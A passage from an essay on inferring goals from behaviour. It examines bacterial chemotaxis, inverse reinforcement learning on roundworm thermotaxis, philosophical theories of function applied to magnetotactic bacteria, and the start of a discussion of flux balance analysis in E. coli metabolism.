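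Sennesh and Ramstead argue that because behaviour results from beliefs and values together, an observer cannot infer an agent's values from its behaviour without knowing independently how it forms its beliefs. One could therefore still say that *E. coli* wants food and mistakes the useless attractant for it. But we know a good deal about the cell's mechanism, and nothing in the pathway from receptor to motor checks whether the attractant was nourishing. Lack of food could never change the supposed belief, so attributing that belief to the cell adds no predictions to "it swims towards whatever binds to these receptors".

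Adler's results are compatible with the evolutionary explanation. Selection may well have kept these receptors because following the chemicals they detect led to food. In that case, the attractant is a *proxy* for food, and the preference for it is one of Wentworth's frozen-in values.

### How good the proxy is

Yang, Pollard and colleagues (2015), in *Relation between chemotaxis and consumption of amino acids in bacteria*, measured how closely attraction matches nutrition for the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. To measure attraction, they attached fluorescent labels to CheY and CheZ and used the light from the cells to track the activity of the signalling pathway. For each amino acid, they found the concentration that produced half the largest response. This was below 10 micromolar for aspartate, serine and cysteine, and above 100 micromolar for glycine. To measure nutrition, they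 grew *E. coli* in a medium with equal amounts of all 20 amino acids and no other source of carbon or nitrogen, and recorded the order in which the amino acids disappeared.

Of the seven amino acids that strongly attracted the cells, the cells consumed six efficiently, and they tended to use up the stronger attractants earlier. They consumed the seventh, asparagine, only without oxygen, which is closer to conditions in the gut. The cells also consumed glutamine efficiently but did not swim towards it.

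An observer who only watched *E. coli* among ordinary amino acids could therefore gather a good deal of data and conclude that it was seeking nutrients. The observer would know where the cells go in that environment but be wrong about what steers them. Better statistics would not help much, because seeking nutrients and following the actual cue would produce nearly the same movements across the whole data set. Adler separated the two by choosing chemicals for which the movements would differ.

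Some attractants are harmful. Serine and cysteine slow the growth of *E. coli* at one millimolar, yet the cells swim towards them. Leucine and valine also slow growth, but they repel the cells. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the cells' rapid consumption of serine and cysteine, but not the other two. They also cite earlier work showing that the main serine receptor fails to adapt at high concentrations, which disables chemotaxis before the cells reach toxic levels. It is hard to say whether this is a defect in the sensor or part of the cell's "preference" for moderate amounts of serine, since the behaviour is the same either way.

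The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* consumes a similar set of amino acids to *E. coli*, but 18 of the 20 attract it, and the strength of the attraction has no obvious relation to how soon it consumes them. It swims towards leucine, isoleucine and valine, though it does not metabolise them in these conditions, and it is not attracted to arginine, which it rapidly consumes. Yang and colleagues suggest that *B. subtilis* uses amino acids as signs of something else, such as a nearby plant root. If so, the attractants are still a proxy for food, but an observer would need to know about the roots to recognise this.

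Later work has found both patterns. Colin and colleagues report several studies in which the most potent attractants were the chemicals that bacteria consume first or start growing on soonest. Bacteria that gained the ability to metabolise pollutants apparently also evolved to swim towards them. But *B. subtilis* seems to follow ethanol as a cue, and *E. coli* swims towards signalling molecules from other bacteria and from mammals.

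Nutrition does affect swimming in *E. coli* over longer periods. The flagella and their motors take up to several percent of the cell's protein and energy budget, according to Colin and colleagues, and cells growing on poor food produce more of this machinery than cells growing on rich food. Over minutes, however, the cell follows its receptors whether or not they lead it to food. The evidence against nutrient uptake as a goal is strongest for steering, and an observer explaining the building of flagella instead might reach a different conclusion.

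### Bacteria that steer by their metabolism

Adler's conclusion does not hold for all bacteria, or even for everything *E. coli* does. Egbert and colleagues describe work on *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, in which three of the results are reversed. Chemicals that resemble its attractants but that it cannot metabolise do not attract it. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the attraction to that chemical only. When another usable food is present, the cells stop swimming towards any of the attractants studied.

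Whether *E. coli* swims towards oxygen depends on the cell chemically using it, and researchers have found signs that the same is true of the nutrients proline and succinate. Adler gave glycerol as one example of a good food that does not attract *E. coli*, but a later group observed the bacteria swimming towards it at similar concentrations.

To find out how little machinery this kind of steering needs, Egbert and colleagues simulated cells with no receptors. Each cell has a very simple metabolism, in which a catalyst uses energy and raw material to make more of itself. The more catalyst there is, the more often the cell tumbles. A cell short of resources mostly runs, so it wanders until it reaches a place where its metabolism does well. It then tumbles so often that it stays there.

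The simulated cells gathered around food, but a uniform supply of a second food stopped them from gathering. When Egbert and colleagues put two foods in different corners and then blocked the metabolism of one, the cells left that food and kept gathering at the other. In another run, a food on the right attracted only cells that had already picked up a necessary ingredient from a strip on the left. The last experiment had a patch of toxin and two resources that increased in perpendicular directions. The cells settled where the combination allowed their metabolism to run well enough, rather than where either resource was most abundant.

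For these cells, "keep the metabolism running" is a much better attribution than "find chemical X". It covers all the results, while a list of attractants would have to change each time the cell met a poison or fed. Still, the amount of catalyst sets the tumbling rate. If an experimenter injected catalyst into a starving cell, the cell would stop and tumble in a barren place, much as the boiler stopped when someone pressed on the thermostat's strip with a pencil. But the catalyst is the working part of the metabolism, so its level is harder to fake than a signal from a surface receptor. Without resources the catalyst would soon run down, and the cell would start to move again.

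The simulation shows that such a mechanism can work, but not that any real bacterium has it. Egbert and colleagues designed the reaction energies by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they were interested in. Still, the simulated cells and *E. coli* would both gather around ordinary food. Telling them apart would require a poison that blocks metabolism or an attractant with no food value.

### The best response to the worst gradient

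Candidate goals can also come from mathematics. A theorist assumes that a response is optimal for some objective, calculates what that response would be, and compares it with the measured response.

The measurement in this case is the cell's reaction to a short pulse of attractant. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* describes its two phases. The motors at first become more likely to turn counterclockwise, which prolongs the run. Then comes a longer period in which they are less likely to do so than before the pulse. If K(s) is the effect of a pulse after a delay of s seconds, the effect of any history of concentrations c is approximately

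effect at time t = ∫ K(s) × c(t − s) ds.

K is positive over the latest second and negative over the seconds before it, so the response depends on how the concentration in the latest second compares with the earlier concentration. When adaptation is exact, the positive and negative parts cancel, and a constant concentration has no effect.

Celani and Vergassola (2010), in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, argued that the response has this shape because it is the *maximin* strategy, meaning that, of all possible responses, it gives the cell the highest minimum uptake of attractant across the distributions it might face. A seminar abstract, *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature*, describes the result in terms of game theory, with a hostile environment as the opponent. In a talk on the work, Vergassola concluded that adaptation evolved to cope with environments that fluctuate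 in space and time, rather than to let the cell sense a wider range of concentrations.

An example with invented numbers shows what this implies about goals. Suppose a cell has three responses and can be in either of two environments, and each number is the amount of attractant it takes up with one response in one environment.

| Response | Smooth gradient | Shifting patches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
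| Climb fast | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Linger | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Compromise | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The compromise is the maximin strategy because its worst case, 4, is the highest of the three. But a cell that maximised its average uptake would also choose the compromise if shifting patches made up between about 57% and 75% of its world. At 60%, the averages are 4.2 for climbing fast, 3.8 for lingering and 4.4 for the compromise. An observer who sees a cell choose the compromise therefore cannot tell whether it is extremely cautious or is maximising its average uptake in a patchy world.

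The same thing happens with the real response. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* uses a different objective, which combines how fast cells first move up a gradient with how well they later gather at the peak. The best response for this objective also closely matches the measured curve. Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, compared strategies in simulated environments and found another that does as well as *E. coli*'s when the spatial distribution of nutrients is complex but changes slowly. A cell using this strategy compares the present concentration with a long-term average, stays put if the present concentration is higher, and otherwise swims away. So the best strategy depends on the assumed environment, and nobody has a record of the environments in which *E. coli* evolved.

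The cell also responds differently to different attractants. Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues (2016) note in *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* that it adapts precisely to aspartate but not to serine, although both signals go through the same pathway. A single objective that requires precise adaptation can't account for both responses.

Work from 2026 makes the choice of objective matter even more. Endres reports a study by Henry Mattingly and colleagues, who measured signalling in single cells and estimated that *E. coli* uses only about 1% of the information available from the molecules arriving at its surface. In their simulations, an ideal cell that used all of it climbed the gradient a few times faster. An observer who assumed the goal was fast climbing would conclude that *E. coli* pursues it rather badly and would model the cell with a low rationality parameter β, while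 one who assumed the goal was worst-case uptake would conclude that the same cell is close to perfect. The mouse example raised the same problem, but here the rival goals differ in kind as well as in strength.

Endres has since proposed yet another objective. In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), he argues that the strategy favours robustness to noise over the use of information. All directions are equally likely after a tumble, and only the length of the run depends on what the cell senses. Noise therefore lengthens some runs and shortens others, and in shallow gradients the effects cancel on average:

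speed up the gradient / swimming speed = αg / 2,

where g is the relative steepness of the gradient and α is a coefficient that depends on the swimming speed. Noise does not appear in the formula. A larger cell such as an amoeba, which estimates the direction of the gradient before it moves, has no such protection, because an error in the estimate sends it the wrong way. If Endres is right, wasting 99% of the information may cost *E. coli* little, though that is hard to square with an ideal cell climbing a few times faster.

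That the response matches an optimum is some evidence about natural selection. The response might have fitted no sensible objective, which would have been puzzling. But researchers proposed these objectives after measuring the curve, so they did not predict it, and several of the objectives fit.

It is much weaker evidence about the cell. The theorist compares the possible responses and considers the worst gradient for each, but nothing in the cell does this. Also, under Kenton and colleagues' test, the maximin goal belongs at most to the cell and natural selection together, because a cell moved to a world where lingering worked better would keep its old response.

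Researchers can also predict how well the cell performs without assigning it a goal. *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (2026) calculates the performance of *E. coli* from the amount and speed of the information that flows from its sensing to its movement and back. The theory needs no fitted parameters when the gradient is shallow and movement depends only weakly on the signal. The researchers decide what counts as good performance, but the theory does not need to assume that the cell prefers it.

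### A roundworm that remembers 20 °C

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and, unlike a bacterium, has a nervous system. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) applied IRL to the movements of real worms in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, which they believed was the first study to identify a freely behaving animal's strategy in this way.

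The researchers raised worms at 20 °C, some with food and some without. They then put 80 to 150 worms at a time on an agar plate with no food and a temperature gradient of about 0.45 °C per centimetre. The middle of the plate was at 17, 20 or 23 °C, and a camera tracked the worms for an hour. The fed worms gathered near 20 °C on all three kinds of plate, while the starved ones avoided that temperature and spread out in the cooler regions.

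IRL needs a list of the states an agent can be in. Yamaguchi and colleagues defined the worm's state by the temperature T and its rate of change dT, rather than by its position on the plate, which the worm has no way of knowing. They included dT because earlier work had shown that heat-sensing neurons called AFD respond to the rate of change.

The method also needs a behaviour model. Theirs starts with what a worm would do if it made no effort to control its movement, which they call the *passive dynamics*. They assumed that such a worm keeps going roughly as before, so that its temperature continues to change at about the same rate, with some random variation. Departing from this costs the worm something, and it has to balance the cost against the reward of the states it reaches. The best policy is then

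P(next state) is proportional to P_passive(next state) × exp(v(next state)),

where v, the *value function*, is the total future reward expected from a state, minus the cost of control. For example, suppose that passive movement is equally likely to take the worm to state A or state B. If v is higher by 0.69 at A, the worm will go to A twice as often as to B. This is the softmax rule from the mouse and the cheese with two changes. The passive dynamics replace the even chance of going either way, and β is fixed at 1.

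Fixing β removes the ambiguity between caring more and choosing more reliably, but only by assuming that one unit of reward is worth exactly one unit of the penalty for control. That penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is about 0.06 in the example.

The computer then searched for the v that made the recorded movements most probable. A penalty kept v similar in neighbouring states, which helps where there are few observations. From v and the passive dynamics, Yamaguchi and colleagues could also calculate the reward function r:

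r(s) = v(s) − log(average of exp(v) over the passive next states).

For the fed worms, v was highest at 20 °C with no change in temperature. At other temperatures, v was higher when the worm's temperature was moving toward 20 °C. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this strategy *directed migration*. They also found *isothermal migration*, in which worms move along a line of constant temperature, whatever that temperature is. Starved worms kept the isothermal strategy, but their v had a dip at 20 °C, and they left that region without using how fast the temperature was changing.

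The team repeated the analysis on worms that lacked one type of neuron.

| Worms | Where they went | What the method recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, normal | close to 20 °C | peak at 20 °C, directed and isothermal migration |
| Starved, normal | away from 20 °C, mostly to cooler areas | dip at 20 °C, isothermal migration only |
| Without AFD | towards the cold | value rises as temperature falls, rate of change irrelevant |
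| Without AWC | close to 20 °C | much like fed, normal worms |
| Without ASI | close to 20 °C | much like fed, normal worms |

AWC neurons also sense temperature, and ASI neurons sense chemicals. Removing AFD is a useful check because AFD neurons signal how fast the temperature is changing, and the part of v that depends on that rate disappeared when they were removed. The method did not use information about which neurons each worm had, so the agreement suggests that it captured a real feature of how fed worms steer.

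A version of v that used both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements of fed worms better than one that used temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Yamaguchi and colleagues shuffled the temperature records to make 1,000 artificial data sets with no strategy in them, and neither type of migration appeared as strongly in these as in the real data (p < 0.001 for each). Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25 °C and followed the recovered v mostly ended up near 20 °C.

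They also ran a small known-reward test, in which they invented a value function, generated movements from it and tried to recover it. The smoothness penalty cut the error by 88.1%. But they generated the movements with the same behaviour model that the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works if worms choose their movements this way, but not whether they do.

### A goal or a summary of movement

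Rearranging the formula for the policy shows that v is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the worm enters a state and how often passive movement would take it there, up to a constant for each starting state. So v is a compressed description of how the worm's movement departs from an assumed drift, and anything the drift leaves out will affect v. For example, if cold stiffened a worm's muscles, the worm would spend more time at low, nearly constant temperatures than the passive dynamics predict, and we would infer that it valued being there.

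The recovered function is still a good summary of the worms' movement. It predicts new movements and distinguishes between strategies that would all bring a worm to 20 °C. A worm could get there by turning whenever the temperature started to move the wrong way, or by preferring 20 °C regardless of the rate of change. The function better fits a third strategy, in which the preferred rate of change depends on how far the worm is from 20 °C. Yamaguchi and colleagues mostly call the result a "strategy", a more cautious word than "preference", which they keep for the reward function. The function is an incomplete description of movement, because it showed no relation to how often the worms made sharp turns.

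It is more doubtful whether 20 °C is a goal. A goal based on temperature requires opposite reward functions for fed and starved worms, whereas a single goal of finding food would cover both, since one group associated 20 °C with food and the other with hunger. Yamaguchi and colleagues favour a similar explanation, suggesting that directed migration comes from a learned association between temperature and food. But their method could not have identified food as the goal, because a reward function can score only the states that the modeller provides, which here were temperature and its rate of change. For the fed worms, 20 °C looks like a proxy, as attractants are for *E. coli*, except that the worms acquired theirs during their own lifetimes.

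One way to test this would be to raise the worms at a different temperature. Worms raised with plenty of food at 17 °C should head for 17 °C if their goal is food, but for 20 °C if they have a built-in preference for that temperature. All the worms in this study grew up at 20 °C.

The worms without AFD neurons pose the same problem as Adler's mutants. Taken literally, their value function implies that losing these sensory neurons made them prefer the cold. They may instead have kept their old goal but lost the ability to tell whether they were approaching it. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that these worms may be unable to decide whether a rise or a fall in temperature is favourable. The method assumes that every worm senses both T and dT, so when a worm cannot, its sensory deficit is represented in v as if it were a preference.

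Sennesh and Ramstead chose *C. elegans* as a model for alignment research because they hoped to avoid this confusion of beliefs with values. In their account, the worm can link cues from different senses but does not learn to associate them over time, so its movement reflects what it senses now and not what it expects later. An observer would then not have to infer its beliefs about the future. They outline a simulation but have not yet tested the idea on worms. The fed and starved worms are a problem for this idea because they moved in opposite ways on the same plates at the same temperatures, depending on their earlier experience. Sennesh and Ramstead could attribute some of this difference to hunger, since their model lets an animal's internal state change how much each attractant matters. But an observer would still need to know what a starved worm has learned to tell whether it dislikes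 20 °C or just doesn't expect to find food there.

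## Bacteria that swim along magnetic field lines

Some bacteria in ponds and coastal seas build tiny magnetic crystals, called *magnetosomes*, and hold them in a chain that works like a compass needle. The Earth's magnetic field aligns the cell with the field lines, and the cell's flagella push it along them. North of the equator the field lines slope down towards geomagnetic north, so a cell that swims north also swims down, away from surface water with more oxygen than it can tolerate. South of the equator the lines slope down towards geomagnetic south, and most of these bacteria swim south.

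The philosopher Fred Dretske made these bacteria famous in *Misrepresentation* (1986). He was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", a state inside an organism that is wrong about the world without anyone having to interpret it. A bar magnet held near the cells can lead them up to their death. A northern cell placed in a southern sea also keeps swimming north, which there takes it to the surface. In the philosopher Feser's (2010) summary of Dretske's first proposal, the cell's alignment means that oxygen-free water lies in that direction, even when a magnet has turned the cell the wrong way.

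Dretske pointed out that the alignment could just as well mean that geomagnetic north lies that way, or only that the local field points that way. If it means only that the local field points that way, the cell beside the bar magnet has made no mistake.

What a state represents and what goal a cell has are different questions, but they are hard to separate in such a simple cell because its alignment with the magnetic field both registers a direction and makes the cell swim that way. Each candidate meaning of the state therefore has a matching candidate goal.

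| Candidate goal | Bar magnet opposing the Earth's field | Move to the other hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the local field | achieved | achieved |
| Swim towards geomagnetic north | missed | achieved |
| Reach oxygen-poor water | missed | missed |
| Survive | missed | missed |

A poison in the sediment would distinguish the last two rows. In both columns the cell lines up with the local field and swims, just as the thermostat regulated the temperature at its own sensor when somebody put a lamp beside it. This behaviour favours the first row. The usual objection is that the crystals' function is not to follow bar magnets, and philosophers have several theories of what would make that true.

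### Selection favours the whole chain

Most of these accounts start from Larry Wright's 1973 analysis of function. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The magnetic crystals lead cells to oxygen-poor water, and cells have the crystals because of this effect, so leading cells to that water is the crystals' function.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two problems with Wright's formula. The formula leaves little room for malfunction, since a part that cannot do Z fails the first condition. It also gives functions to the wrong things. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. The current flows because he is holding on, and he is holding on because it flows, so by the formula the function of his grip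 is to conduct electricity.

Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), and Karen Neander, in a 1991 paper, defended accounts of function that refer specifically to selection, which philosophers call *selected-effect* accounts. By Neander's definition, the function of a part is to do whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused the genes behind the part to be selected. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin therefore still has the function of secreting it. These accounts seem to let Dretske say that a bacterium misled by a bar magnet is making a mistake, because its crystals are not doing what its ancestors' crystals were selected for doing.

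But the ancestors' crystals had a series of effects. They turned the cell along the local field, which pointed it north and so took it down to oxygen-poor water, where it survived and divided. The ancestors that gained by swimming north were the same ones that gained by reaching oxygen-poor water, so we could not tell from a complete record of who survived which of the two to call the function. Neander noticed the same problem in an example about antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, so they could move to higher ground, eat richer pasture, resist disease and leave more offspring. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects.

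Selection history rules out some possible functions of the crystals. For example, biologists collect these bacteria with magnets, but enabling this is not the crystals' function on any selected-effect account. However, selection history doesn't rule out any row of the table.

### Millikan and Neander choose different links

In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007), Millikan works out what the crystals' pull represents by looking at the systems that react to it. Those systems move the cell, and they helped its ancestors only when the pull was towards oxygen-free water, so the pull represents the direction of that water. DeLancey's teaching notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, contrast this with causal theories. Magnetic north, not oxygen, turns the crystals, so on a causal theory they should indicate north, but it is hard to see what use north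 is to a bacterium. On Millikan's theory, the bar magnet and the change of hemisphere both make the crystals misrepresent where oxygen-free water is.

Neander determines what a signal represents by looking at what produces it. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains her theory with a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured the system for responding to it. On Neander's theory, the frog therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan says it represents "frog food".

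Neander adds a rule to stop the answer from shrinking to the light on the frog's retina. If a system responds to something nearby as a means of responding to something further away, the thing further away is what it represents. Applied to the bacterium, her theory excludes oxygen, because the crystals don't respond to it. They respond to the local field, and that was how the ancestors responded to the Earth's field. The answer should then be geomagnetic north, which makes the bar magnet a source of error but not the change of hemisphere. (Neander's theory covers sensory systems, and a chain of magnets may not qualify as one.)

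So two theories that agree about the history of selection put the same cell in different rows of the table. Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu as an objection to Millikan's choice. A mutation makes kimu enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, their inner state represents the absence of predators, which a kimu may never have seen and could not recognise. Pietroski proposes a test in which someone plants a red flag among the predators and the kimu eagerly join them.

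The flag plays the same role as the bar magnet, and I expect most people would agree with Pietroski about what the kimu want. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. It is a better reason, but an observer who assumed the kimu climb for that reason would wrongly predict how they respond to the flag.

Dretske's own solution was to require learning. A cell with one way of detecting oxygen-free water detects it only by detecting something nearer, so the cell's state could mean "magnetic north" instead. Adding a light sensor would not help, because the state could then mean "magnetic north or dim light". But if a creature can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed list of signs will cover what its state means. The objection is that if misrepresentation requires learning, innate perception could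 never be mistaken. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that none of the existing accounts solves the problem, and offers another. Bergman would rather accept that some representations have no definite content, much as "bald" has no exact boundary. He also argues that this indeterminacy need not spread to human beliefs and desires. Bergman's position seems to me the most reasonable one for Dretske's bacterium, because everyone in the dispute agrees about what turns the cell and what turning did for its ancestors, and no experiment on the cell depends on the answer.

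### The cells also sense oxygen

The real bacteria are more complicated than Dretske's. They also sense oxygen, and *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* describes two ways they use oxygen levels and the magnetic field together.

*Axial* cells use the field only as a line to swim along. They track whether oxygen is rising or falling as they move, and reverse when they leave the layer that suits them. Which end of the line is north makes no difference to them, and reversing the field did not change the depths at which they lived.

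*Polar* cells use two oxygen thresholds. When oxygen is above the upper threshold, the cell swims in the magnetic direction that normally leads down until oxygen falls below the lower threshold, and then it swims back. If someone reverses the field while a polar cell is above its upper threshold, the cell will swim up, where oxygen stays above the threshold, so it won't turn round. Dretske's fatal error can therefore happen to polar cells, whereas an axial cell would find its way back.

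Describing the goal as "oxygen-free water" is also wrong for many species. The best-studied one, *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense*, gathers where there are 2 to 4 micromoles of oxygen per litre, compared with 216 at the surface. Millikan's method can accommodate this correction because it depends on what the cells need, but anyone who tried to help the cells using the old description would suffocate them. Frankel and Bazylinski (2009), in *Magnetosomes and Magneto-Aerotaxis*, add that trips above and below the preferred layer may also benefit cells by giving them access to more nutrients.

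Oxygen does much better on Powers's test for a controlled variable than the attractants of *E. coli* did. Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, describe earlier work in which *M. gryphiswaldense* cells gathered on one side of an oxygen-free drop of water. When oxygen entered, they immediately swam to the opposite side. The magnetic field had not changed, so neither "go north" nor "follow the field" predicts the reversal.

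### Separating north from low oxygen

Weigel and Pfeiffer's own experiments are directly relevant to the problem of the chain. They grew *M. gryphiswaldense* in still tubes with more oxygen at the top, and used coils to set the direction of the magnetic field. After about ten generations, most cells were north-seeking in a northern-type field and south-seeking in a southern-type field, which in each case was the direction that led to less oxygen.

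They then put the cells in thin glass tubes, sealed at one end so that oxygen entered only from the other, and waited three hours for a band of cells to form at the preferred oxygen level. In a northern-type field, the southern-type culture's band was 75% fainter at its peak than the northern-type culture's. When they reversed the field, the northern-type culture's band was about 70% fainter than the southern-type culture's. Cultures grown without a field contained both types and produced bands about half as bright as the brightest.

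In nature, selection favoured bacteria that both swam north and reached low oxygen. The coils separated the two, and over ten generations the population stopped swimming north but continued to seek low oxygen. This supports the view that, historically, swimming north was a means of reaching low oxygen rather than the reverse. A record of survivors could not have provided this evidence.

Unfortunately, the same reasoning also applies beyond oxygen. If the cells could no longer grow in oxygen-poor water, we should expect later generations to abandon it too. Reproduction is the only link in the chain that selection would always preserve, and Wentworth had good grounds for rejecting it as the cell's own goal. Experiments on one cell tend to move the inferred goal towards the local field, while experiments on its lineage move it towards descendants. Oxygen is not an arbitrary stopping place between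 them, because the cell has a sensor for it.

It is also unclear whether selection accounts for all of the adaptation. Weigel and Pfeiffer leave open the possibility that single cells can switch polarity by some unknown mechanism. If so, individual cells would be doing some of the adapting, which matters for Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent.

In a glass tube, mutants with no crystals formed bands about as well as magnetic cells with the right polarity, and clearly better than cells with the wrong one, so the benefit of the crystals is not obvious. Weigel and Pfeiffer suggest that magnetism may help more in sediment, where cells have less room to move, and some earlier experiments did find a benefit. But the crystals have a selected-effect function only if they helped the cells' ancestors, and philosophers cannot simply take that biological claim from the textbook story.

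### South-seekers in a northern pond

In July 2004, Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards found a population that seemed to contradict that account (*South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere*, 2006). In Salt Pond, a small marine basin in Massachusetts, they sampled a bacterium they called the barbell, which forms short chains of round cells. They used the standard test, watching which way the cells swam in a drop of water exposed to air and a magnetic field. Over 90% of the barbells swam south.

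In Massachusetts, south along the field lines is up. If the barbells swam south in the pond, they should have been heading for water that harmed them, yet there were about 46,000 of them per millilitre in narrow layers just below the point where oxygen runs out. North-seeking species lived in the same water. Polarity also varied with water chemistry in samples from the following summer, with south-seekers making up an average of 12% of the magnetic bacteria in the more oxidising water and 1.3% in the less oxidising water.

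Simmons and colleagues concluded that the accepted model could not explain south polarity. They also doubted the drop test, because cells in a layered pond rarely if ever meet as much oxygen as there is in a drop of water under air. The cells may steer quite differently in their habitat. An observer who had only the drop test would conclude that the barbell wants to reach the surface. Unusual conditions, such as Adler's useless attractants, can show what a mechanism responds to, but they can mislead about what the response achieves in ordinary life.

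Dretske, Millikan and Neander could assume they knew what the crystals had done for the bacteria's ancestors and argue about how to describe it. But nobody knows what south polarity did for the barbell's ancestors, so a selected-effect theorist has no known chain of effects from which to choose the function.

### Functions without a history

This ignorance is one reason to want an account of function that does not depend on the past. Another is that if a cell identical in every molecule to a northern one formed by accident, it would swim down just as well, but its crystals would have no function on a selected-effect account.

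Robert Cummins argued in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that a part's function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of the larger system we are trying to explain. On this *causal-role* account, a function doesn't have to explain why the part is there. The crystals' function is to align the cell with the field if we want to explain how it keeps a straight course, and to shorten the search if we want to explain how it reaches its preferred layer. The account describes what biologists do in the laboratory very well, and it gives the accidental cell its functions back. But we choose the capacity, so someone explaining how magnets can gather bacteria from mud could say that the crystals' function is to make that possible. We therefore can't use a causal-role account to infer the cell's goal unless we have already decided what that goal is.

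*Organisational* accounts try to identify the capacity that matters by looking at the system itself. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed that a trait has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the trait. Magnetic bacteria fit this account well, because their magnetosomes help them reach low-oxygen water, which supports both growth and the formation of more magnetosomes.

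On this account, the crystals' function is to help maintain the cell, and the natural candidate for the cell's goal is its own maintenance. That gives a principled reason to prefer survival over the local field as the goal. The account is less helpful with Dretske's example. When a polar cell crosses the equator, its crystals stop helping to maintain it, so they seem to lose their function instead of failing to perform it. To call this a failure, the theorist has to appeal to how the cell worked before the move, which makes function depend partly on history again. The mutants raise a different doubt, since they manage equally well without crystals in a glass tube and so, at least there, don't rely on them for maintenance.

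Ernest Nagel and, more recently, the biologist Daniel McShea identify goal-directed systems by their behaviour. On their account, a system is goal-directed if it shows *persistence*, returning to its course after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, reaching the same end from different starting points. Both come in degrees. The approach closely resembles feedback accounts of purpose but does not require a feedback mechanism.

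Dretske's simplified bacterium shows persistence towards the local field, because the field turns it back if something knocks it sideways. A compass needle does the same, which suggests that the standard is too generous. The real cells show persistence and plasticity towards a level of oxygen, since they return to it from both higher and lower concentrations. Polar cells do so only while the field points the right way, whereas axial cells and the mutants do so whichever way it points. By this measure the non-magnetic mutant is more reliably directed at low oxygen than a polar cell with its compass, which I think is right. This account is also the most useful of these for predicting where the cells will go.

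### Traits with a common purpose

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha asks the prior question of when biologists may treat an evolved organism as an agent at all. His main condition is *unity of purpose*, meaning that the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, so that their functions complement each other. This unity can fail, for example, when genes spread at the expense of the organism carrying them.

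A north-seeking cell in a northern pond meets Okasha's condition fairly well. Its crystals, flagella and oxygen sensor all help bring it to water where it can grow. Their working together is a better reason to attribute a goal to the cell than the behaviour of any one part, and it excludes the compass needle. But the traits are united by their contribution to survival and reproduction, so the condition can justify treating the cell as an agent without showing that it pursues anything other than what selection favoured.

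The condition is harder to apply to the cells that swim the wrong way. Even after ten generations in a steady field, Weigel and Pfeiffer's cultures always contained some. One suggestion is that these cells are a form of insurance, because they would found the next population if the field reversed. Such a cell's flagella and oxygen sensor serve its own survival, but its polarity works against that survival. If the suggestion is right, the purpose that unites these parts belongs to the lineage rather than the cell. A difficulty with this explanation is that the Earth's field takes thousands of years to reverse, while *M. gryphiswaldense* can change its prevailing polarity in a few days.

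## The metabolism of E. coli

A bacterium that has reached its food still has to turn it into energy and new cell material. For over twenty years, biologists have measured this chemistry in *E. coli* and tried to work out what objective it serves. They write the supposed objective as an equation so they can fit it to data.

The equation comes from *flux balance analysis* (FBA), a method for predicting how fast each reaction in a cell runs. The rate of a reaction is its *flux*. A table S has one row for each chemical and one column for each reaction, and each entry gives the number of molecules of the chemical that the reaction makes (positive) or uses up (negative). FBA then solves this problem:

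maximise c · v, subject to Sv = 0 and v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max.

Here v is the list of all the fluxes. The condition Sv = 0 means that the cell makes and uses up each internal chemical at the same rate. The bounds on v reflect how much food is available and which reactions can run in only one direction. The list c gives each reaction a weight, and c · v is the weighted sum of the fluxes. In effect c is a utility function, and the behaviour model is perfect maximisation.

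Usually the only nonzero entry of c is the one for the "biomass" reaction, a bookkeeping device that no enzyme carries out. It converts amino acids, lipids, nucleic acids and other components into a unit of new cell, in the proportions found in real cells, so maximising it stands for maximising growth. Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*, treat this choice as a hypothesis about what natural selection favours. Feist and Palsson (2016), in *What do cells actually want?*, a commentary on that work, also take the objective to represent how organisms change over many generations. Wentworth would object that a cell need not pursue what selection favoured. Researchers can avoid assuming growth by measuring the fluxes and looking for the c that fits them.

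### Working back from the fluxes

Researchers estimate fluxes by feeding cells nutrients that contain a heavy form of carbon and tracking where the heavy atoms end up. Zhao and colleagues' method, inverse FBA (invFBA), then searches for a c that would make the measured fluxes optimal, or as close to optimal as possible.

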